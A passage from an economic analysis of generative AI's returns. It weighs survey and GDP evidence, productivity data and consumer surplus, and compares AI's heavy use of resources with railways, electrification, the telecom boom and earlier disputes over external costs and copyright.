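Critics often cite the claim that 95% of companies get no return from generative AI. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's Project NANDA. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. Of the organizations they studied, 60% had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had tried one, and 5% had put one to use with a measurable effect.

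The report's 95% figure includes companies that never tried a custom tool. Among those that did, one in four succeeded. General chatbots did better, and about 40% of organizations put them to use. Employees at more than 90% of the companies also used personal chatbot accounts for work, and any time they saved would have been hard to find in a company's financial records. The report is decent evidence that custom projects often fail, but its sample is small and unrepresentative, and companies that measured no return may still have had one.

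A larger survey also found few gains. *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper described in American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of businesses used AI, more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Many of those firms had barely started using AI, and the models were much weaker for part of that period.

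American executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) were more positive. They reported gains mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. But the gains the researchers could measure were smaller than those the executives perceived. Fortune (2026) reports that Federal Reserve researchers attribute this gap to delays before the extra output appears. The executives may also be overestimating their gains, as METR's programmers did.

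Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, divides firms into three groups in an interview with Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Some firms are less productive at first, because they hire people to work out how to use AI before it produces anything. Most hardly use it, and perhaps 10% gain a lot. If all firms were the same size, and 30% lost 1% of their output, 60% saw no change and 10% gained 10%, average output would rise by 0.7%, even though managers at 90% of the firms could truthfully report no gain from AI.

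### Why data centers add so little to GDP

The claim that AI already props up the US economy is mostly about construction, which is a cost of AI and little evidence of its benefits. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened if data center investment had stayed on its 2015 to 2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, annual spending was 1.3% of GDP above that trend, but by Furman's estimate the extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

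Imports account for nearly all of the difference. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up spending and subtract imports. If a firm spends $100 million on a data center and $75 million of that buys foreign equipment, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $75 million, and GDP rises by $25 million. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes abroad, which leaves a quarter of 1.3%, or about 0.3%.

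The boom in AI shares had a comparable effect, because people spend more when their shares rise in value. Including it roughly doubles the figure, to 0.6%. In Furman's model, if both booms ended, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year. That is well short of a recession, though he stresses that this is only one model.

Larger estimates usually measure growth over a short period. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Fed economists estimate AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the first quarter's 2.1% annualized growth. Growth at an annual rate of 0.73% for one quarter makes GDP only about 0.18% larger, which is compatible with Furman's result. Furman himself calculated the older figure that information technology investment accounted for 92% of US growth in early 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes him cautioning that, without the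 boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have offset about half of the lost growth.

A data center adds to GDP while it is being built, even if nobody ever uses it. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP figures can for this reason overstate AI's immediate contribution, and that they can also understate the benefits that later spread to other firms. Economists look for those benefits in productivity, usually measured as output per hour of work.

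### Has productivity risen?

US productivity has grown faster in recent years, but AI probably explains little of it. Furman calls the signs of an AI effect "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the pickup began before generative AI spread. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) shows that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI. But a few industries account for most of the national gain, and the paper finds that AI use explains little of the shift.

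Other economists see larger gains in the same data. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson pointed to a revision that cut the number of American jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 (Fortune, 2026). If fewer people produced the same output, each produced more on average, but this calculation doesn't show why. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment.

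Furman told Feng in July that AI might have raised productivity by about 0.5% in total since 2019. In a US economy of about $34 trillion, that is around $170 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $108 billion a year worldwide at their latest quarterly rate, so American users may already be getting back more than they pay those two firms. But other companies also sell AI, and Furman's figure is an informal guess. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that he sees no "AI miracle" in the data.

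Large gains in trials are compatible with tiny ones in the national figures. Take a trial in which AI cuts the time for a task by 30%:

- If the task fills a fifth of the working week, AI saves 6% of the worker's time.
- If a third of all workers use it, the national saving is 2%.
- If they spend half the saved time on useful work, output rises by about 1%.

The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that some published estimates assume workers put all the saved time to productive use. The 30% may also be too high for ordinary offices. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out that researchers often train participants and tell them to use the tool, whereas most employees have to work it out for themselves. Workers who finish early and take the time off still benefit, but productivity figures don't measure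 that benefit.

### What free chatbots are worth to users

Consumer surplus is the value that buyers get above the price they pay. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot and pays $20 has a surplus of $10. If the chatbot is free, the surplus is the whole $30, but GDP includes none of it because no money changes hands.

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in August 2025 that generative AI gave Americans a surplus of $97 billion in 2024. They offered people varying sums to give up access for a month and found that the average user wanted about $98. Over twelve months and roughly 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion. Stanford's 2026 AI Index gives a newer figure of $172 billion a year.

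The method has worked for other free services, and official statistics omit real benefits. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) recalls Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that the internet would matter no more than the fax machine. He then cites later studies that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and home internet access.

But the amount people would demand to give up a chatbot today can exceed what they have gained from its existence. For example, a programmer might once have received $60 worth of help a month from a free forum. The programmer now gets $100 worth from a chatbot, and the forum has died because everyone else switched too. The programmer would demand $100 a month to give up the chatbot, but gains only $40 a month compared with a world without language models.

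Competition between users can also inflate the estimates. A student might want $100 to give up a chatbot while classmates keep theirs, yet lose nothing if the whole class gave it up. People don't gain from every AI product they use, since the experiment with Google's search summaries found no measurable rise in satisfaction.

The surplus is probably still large. Even if half of the $172 billion reflected lost alternatives and rivalry, Americans would gain $86 billion a year beyond what they pay. For most people who use chatbots by choice, the relationship looks like mutualism.

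### Who gains and who pays

The gains don't necessarily go to the people who do the work. If AI lets a call center handle 10% more customers, the owners may keep the savings as profit, competition may force them to lower prices, or the staff may get higher pay. The employer may also dismiss one agent in eleven. The economist Syverson (2026) lists the division of the gains between workers and owners of capital among the open questions about AI, along with its effects on different industries and income groups. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, said that the workers AI is most likely to replace aren't the ones who benefit from using it.

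People who don't use AI can lose too. Laptop buyers, for example, have had to pay more because memory chips have become more expensive. Carollo and colleagues find that such price rises have been large enough to affect overall inflation, while most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The gains from AI shares go to shareholders.

Adding up everyone's gains and losses can therefore be misleading. If each year search summaries are worth $20 to each of 1,000 cooks and cost a recipe writer $10,000, the net gain is $10,000. The cooks, or Google on their behalf, could pay the writer $10,000 and still be ahead. Economists call such a change a potential improvement because the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't. The biologists' definition depends on what happens to the host, in this case the writer, so the cooks' gains don't offset her loss until someone pays her.

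## Is heavy resource use normal when a technology spreads?

Defenders of AI firms answer complaints about capital, power and water by pointing to history. They say new technologies nearly always consume a lot of resources before they make money, and that people who judge them early often get them wrong. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Maybe there is no AI bubble*, complains that companies fell forests and drain aquifers for a product "that has yet to prove its commercial value". The Economist reached a similar verdict on Britain's railways in 1855, and few people now regret that Britain built them.

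### Why the benefits can arrive late

The best-known source for this history is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and divide AI's spread into four stages: researchers improve the models, firms turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. The last two stages depend on how quickly people, organizations and laws change, so a firm can release a better model to hundreds of millions of people overnight without changing much of their work. In a follow-up guide, they note that nearly a year after ChatGPT's first "thinking" models came out, less than 1% of its users tried one on any given day.

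EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes adoption as far faster than in earlier waves of computing. Fast adoption is compatible with slow reorganization, because someone who opens a chatbot once a week counts as an adopter without having reorganized much around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't offer this history as an excuse for the industry's use of resources, since a technology that is "normal" in their sense can still do harm. The journalist Derek Thompson summarizes them as saying that bubbles and powerful monopolies are normal too. A review on the legal site Jotwell adds that their argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms, including environmental harms.

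Economics gives the defense better support. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) explain how early spending on reorganization can hide a technology's value. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and work out how to use a new technology. Statisticians count the goods but not the new procedures, which we can value at what the ten workers would otherwise have made.

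| Period | Goods | Uncounted procedures | Measured output per worker | Full output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Years 1 and 2 | $9 million | $1 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Year 3 onward | $11.5 million | $0 | $115,000 | $115,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 28%, although the firm's actual gain is 15%. On a graph, the fall and rise look like a J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted US figures for uncounted investment of this kind, mostly in software, and found that productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The effect of AI at that time was small but growing.

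The J-curve explains why weak early figures are compatible with a large later gain, but we can't use it to predict whether one will follow. The figures for the first two years would have been the same if the ten workers' procedures had turned out to be useless.

### Forty years of electric motors

Factory electrification is the classic example of a technology whose benefits arrived late. Engineers had the dynamo in the 1870s, but American factories took nearly half a century to reorganize around it, according to DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, which draws on the economic historian Paul David. In a 1990 paper, David estimated that electric motors supplied under 5% of factories' mechanical power around 1900 and about half around 1920. Productivity growth in manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, and he attributed about half of the acceleration to the motors.

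The delay occurred because owners had to redesign their factories to gain much from electricity. A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. At first, owners replaced only the engine with a large electric motor, which gained them almost nothing. Buteau, in *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, explains that the gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then remove the shafts, move into lighter single-story buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Many owners sensibly waited to do this until their old buildings wore out.

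An economist who assessed electric factories in 1900 would therefore have found a lot of spending and little benefit. The surveys in which most firms report no gain from AI could be a poor guide to its future for the same reason.

### Britain's railway mania

The British railway boom of the 1840s shows what can happen to investors while people wait for a technology's benefits. The figures in the table come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), a history of that boom.

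| Year | Railway investment as a share of GDP | Miles in service | Yearly revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2.4% | 2,441 | £2,499 |
| 1847 | 7.3% | 3,945 | £2,129 |
| 1848 | 5.7% | 5,345 | £1,833 |
| 1850 | 2.5% | 6,621 | £1,918 |
| 1856 | 1.2% | 8,707 | £2,527 |

Companies more than doubled the length of the railway network in three years, and revenue per mile fell by 27%. Revenue per mile did not return to its 1845 level until 1856. Share prices peaked in mid-1845, but spending did not peak until two years later because investors had committed themselves in advance. In a typical scheme, a £1 deposit secured a £20 share, and the company called for the rest as it built the line, so shareholders kept paying for years while their shares lost value.

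Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, estimates that railway investors who had hoped for dividends of 10% a year received about 2.8% from 1849 to 1858. On £1,000 of shares at their original price, that was £28 a year instead of £100, when government bonds would have paid about £30 with no risk. Charlotte Brontë owned shares in a northern line that rose from an original price of £50 to £120 and were worth £20 by late 1849.

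But the lines remained, and by 1860 Britain had over 10,000 miles of railway, which earned twice as much as in 1850 and carried freight that had once gone by canal and cart. Passengers and shippers gained from track on which investors had lost money. These shareholders had bought their shares by choice, so by the test used for AI's investors, they weren't hosts of a parasite either.

An earlier railway boom supports the defense more directly. Investors put about £70 million into British railways in the 1830s, and share prices soon collapsed. Anyone who called it a bubble in 1837 seemed to be right. But Odlyzko (2010) argues in *This time is different* that this huge speculation succeeded, because the lines went on to pay more than government bonds did. That success misled people in the 1840s, who took it as proof that the next round of railways would pay as well.

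### Cable that nobody used yet

The telecom boom of the late 1990s followed a similar course. Listed American telecom companies raised their yearly investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, according to the World Bank's *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026). When the industry crashed in 2002, customers were using only 2.7% of the fiber-optic lines. The companies owed about $1 trillion, and 23 of them went bankrupt.

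One cause was a false claim, repeated by executives and officials, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Engineers who measured it found that it was doubling roughly once a year. Over three years, the first rate multiplies traffic by about 2,000 and the second by 8, so a company that built for the first would have had over 99% of its capacity idle. The World Bank cites a 2018 analysis which estimated that the computing used for AI was doubling every 3.4 months, or about every 100 days.

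The 2.7% figure overstates the waste. Digging the trench is the expensive part of laying cable, so companies put in many more strands than they needed, at little extra cost. The spare strands didn't wear out much, and the next owners got them cheaply. Global Crossing listed $22.4 billion in assets when it went bankrupt in 2002, and a buyer then took 61.5% of the company for $250 million. Such cheap capacity later helped carry online video.

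### Can overbuilding be sensible?

Investors may overbuild even when they are rational. Li (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?*, describes a model in which nobody knows how big a new technology is. Investors find out only by building until another unit is no longer profitable, and by then they have built too much.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a technology will support 10 data centers, a 25% chance that it will support 30, and a 25% chance that it will support 100. Investors build 10, and all 10 fill up. The only possibilities left are 30 and 100, which are now equally likely. If a full data center earns back more than twice its cost and an empty one earns nothing, it makes sense to build all 100, even though there is a 50% chance that 70 of them will stand empty.

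Early success made these investors more optimistic. Li proves that this leads to accelerating investment if the chance that a technology has reached its limit at a given size, having not done so before, falls by more than half whenever the size doubles. Li also finds that US investment in equipment and intellectual property in early 2026 was only slightly below its 2000 peak of 11.5% of GDP. Li concludes that governments shouldn't necessarily curb such a boom, even if it may end badly.

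Odlyzko judges the railway investors more harshly. In his account, reliable figures showed before the lines were built that there wouldn't be enough traffic, and the investors ignored them. So we can't tell from a crash whether investors made a reasonable bet or a foolish one, though the difference hardly matters to people who never invested.

### AI spending on the same scale

As a share of the economy, AI investment has already passed the telecom boom but is far below the railway mania. The estimates differ mainly in what they count. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counts only AI-related investment inside the United States. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, counts all spending by the big cloud companies, including on projects abroad. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects the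 total investment in American AI campuses.

| Build-out | Share of GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | 7.3% | Odlyzko |
| US telecom, 2000 | 1.2% | Slok |
| AI infrastructure in the US, early 2026 | 0.8% | Juniewicz |
| Big cloud companies, 2025 | 1.4% | Slok |
| Big cloud companies, 2026 (expected) | About 2% | World Bank |
| Big cloud companies, 2027–2029 (expected) | About 3% | Slok |
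| US AI campuses, average for 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.6% | Van Nieuwerburgh |

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that AI will take a larger share of the American economy than canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecom did. The projection assumes that developers will finish 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032 at about $41 billion a gigawatt, but lenders may refuse to fund those plans. Even if the capacity is built, AI's share would be little more than half of the 6.6% of GDP that Slok gives for the peak of the American housing boom in 2005.

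The size of the spending matters less than how long the assets last. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment. If this equipment lasts five years, the buildings and power supply last thirty, and railway track or cable lasts forty, then an AI campus loses about $14.40 a year for every $100 invested, and a railway loses $2.50. The campus has to earn nearly six times as much to replace what wears out. After ten years without replacements, about $22 of each $100 invested in the campus is left, compared with $75 for the railway.

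*The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution in India, calls AI a "productive bubble" whose infrastructure will probably outlast the firms that paid for it, as railways and unused fiber did. That is plausible for the buildings and grid connections, which are a third of the cost, but wrong for most of the rest. Spare fiber also cost almost nothing, while an unused chip costs as much as one in use.

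Short-lived chips are also a problem for the argument from electrification. If firms need forty years to reorganize around AI, as they did around electric motors, developers will have to buy eight generations of chips before the full benefit arrives, and someone will have to fund each one. However, a bust wouldn't destroy what researchers have learned, and a trained model can run on later, cheaper hardware. This knowledge and these models may outlast a bust as railway track did, although the leading firms keep their best models to themselves.

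### The forecast that computers would take half the grid

Alarms about computers and electricity have been badly wrong before. In a May 1999 Forbes article, "Dig more coal – the PCs are coming", Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, or 13% counting all other computers and chips and their manufacture. They thought it reasonable to expect the digital economy to use half the grid's power within ten years.

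Huber and Mills wanted more power stations, and Mills had written the underlying report for a group with backing from the coal industry. But banks and politicians repeated the figures, and by the time of California's power shortages in 2000 and 2001, many people took them as fact.

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the calculation overstated the internet's electricity use about eightfold. Mills had assumed, for example, that a personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, but an ordinary desktop and monitor drew under 200 when measured. In 2001, the laboratory made a fuller count and found that office and network equipment used about 2% of American electricity, or 3% including telephone equipment and electronics manufacturing. Ten years after the forecast, data centers used roughly 2%.

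In a 2020 paper in Science, Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated that the world's data centers used 194 terawatt-hours in 2010 and 205 in 2018, an increase of 6%. Over the same period, the amount of computing done in data centers grew to 6.5 times its 2010 level. On average, computing grew 26% a year, while the energy used per unit of computing fell 20% a year.

Those two rates almost cancel out, but a modest change in either makes the total rise. The first row of the table is close to what happened from 2010 to 2018, and the other rows are hypothetical.

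| Yearly growth in computing | Yearly fall in energy per unit | Yearly change in electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 20% | +1% |
| 26% | 10% | +13% |
| 60% | 20% | +28% |

Both rates changed. Firms could make some of the savings before 2018 only once. Operators had many servers that sat almost idle, and they learned to run the work of several on one machine. Companies also closed their own server rooms and rented space in large, efficient data centers. A firm that moved from a building with a power usage effectiveness of 2.0 to one with 1.1 saved 45% of its electricity. Perfect cooling could then save it only another 9%.

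An ordinary server draws a few hundred watts, while one with eight AI chips can draw 10,000. In a 2024 report, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley wrote that electricity use by American data centers began to rise in 2017, when servers with AI chips became numerous enough to affect the total. American data centers used about 60 terawatt-hours a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 in 2018 and 176 in 2023. Estimates of worldwide use rose about 13% a year, from 205 terawatt-hours in 2018 to the IEA's 485 in 2025, though the two estimates use different methods.

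Huber and Mills's error is therefore a poor guide to the present dispute. They were wrong about how much electricity computers were using in 1999, and measuring the computers' power use was enough to show it. Today's concern is based on an increase that has already happened. Forecasts for 2030 could still be much too high, especially where they count every announced project, but the earlier years of flat electricity use don't make that more likely. Masanet and colleagues warned at the time that known efficiency improvements could offset about one more doubling of computing, but not indefinite growth.

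### What a list of successes leaves out

People choose railways, electricity and the internet as examples because they know these technologies succeeded. Suppose 20 new technologies each absorb a lot of capital early on and five pay off. Someone who looked only at those five might conclude that heavy resource use leads to success, even though three in four of the technologies that used heavy resources failed.

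Examples of failed investment are easy to find. In the 1820s, British investors put £43 million, over a tenth of a year's GDP, into Latin American mines, foreign loans and similar ventures, and by the 1840s the public regarded almost all of it as lost. Canals worked, but railroads made many redundant within decades. EconoFact suggests that a later kind of AI could do the same to language models. The economist Paul Krugman adds two cases that don't fit the usual pattern. The productivity boom from information technology faded disappointingly early, and the great boom after the Second World War didn't depend on radical new technology.

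AI may also differ in kind from earlier technologies. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to conclude from AI's gradual effects that it resembles them. The mathematical results of 2026 have no parallel in the history of fiber or railways. They could mean that AI will justify the resources it uses sooner than electric motors did, but they could equally mean that we can learn little from past experience about the harm AI might do.

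Both good and bad technologies have started out using large amounts of capital, power or water, so heavy use is not evidence that a technology is parasitic or that its benefits will follow.

Even a technology that succeeds can leave some people worse off for the rest of their lives. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) reports that in the early Industrial Revolution, output per worker rose while real wages stagnated, and wages caught up with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century. A weaver who lost his trade in 1810 gained little from the wages of 1870, and the biologists' test is about the effect on him.

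### Did earlier builders pay for what they used?

Railways, coal and cars all imposed external costs, and governments eventually made people reduce or pay for them. Defenders who call AI's external costs normal seldom mention that governments did this. Sparks from steam locomotives, for example, set fire to crops. In 1860 an English court decided that a railway with permission from Parliament didn't have to compensate the landowner unless it had been careless. Farmers bore the loss for another 45 years, until the Railway Fires Act of 1905 made railways pay for burned crops up to a limit.

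Coal smoke killed at least 4,000 Londoners during a few days of smog in December 1952, and Parliament restricted it in 1956. New American cars emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did, because the government set limits that carmakers had to meet. Nobody had to give up trains, electricity or cars. Pollution fell because people complained and legislators acted, often decades later, not simply because the technologies matured. Complaints about the turbines beside AI data centers have yet to bring about similar reductions.

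Railway companies paid for their most important input, land, from the start. When owners refused to sell, Parliament let the companies force a sale, but only after long hearings, and they still had to pay the owner even though the railway was good for the country. Applied to AI, this precedent suggests that firms should be able to use text without every writer's consent, but should pay for it.

Text differs from land because a writer keeps an article after a developer copies it, whereas a farmer loses the field. A greater difference is that an AI Overview uses recipes to compete with the sites that publish them, while the earlier technologies competed with their rivals without using their work. Railways ruined many stagecoach operators but did not use stagecoaches as an input. Electric motors did not draw on the work of the companies that made belts and shafts for steam engines, and fiber-optic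 cable carried telephone calls without first copying anyone's conversations.

A better precedent for that is the player piano, which read music from holes in a paper roll. Manufacturers copied popular songs onto rolls without paying the composers, whose income came largely from sheet music. In 1908 the US Supreme Court ruled that the rolls didn't infringe copyright, because people couldn't read them as music. Congress changed the law the following year. Under the new law, once a composer had allowed one company to reproduce a song mechanically, any other company could do so for two cents a copy.
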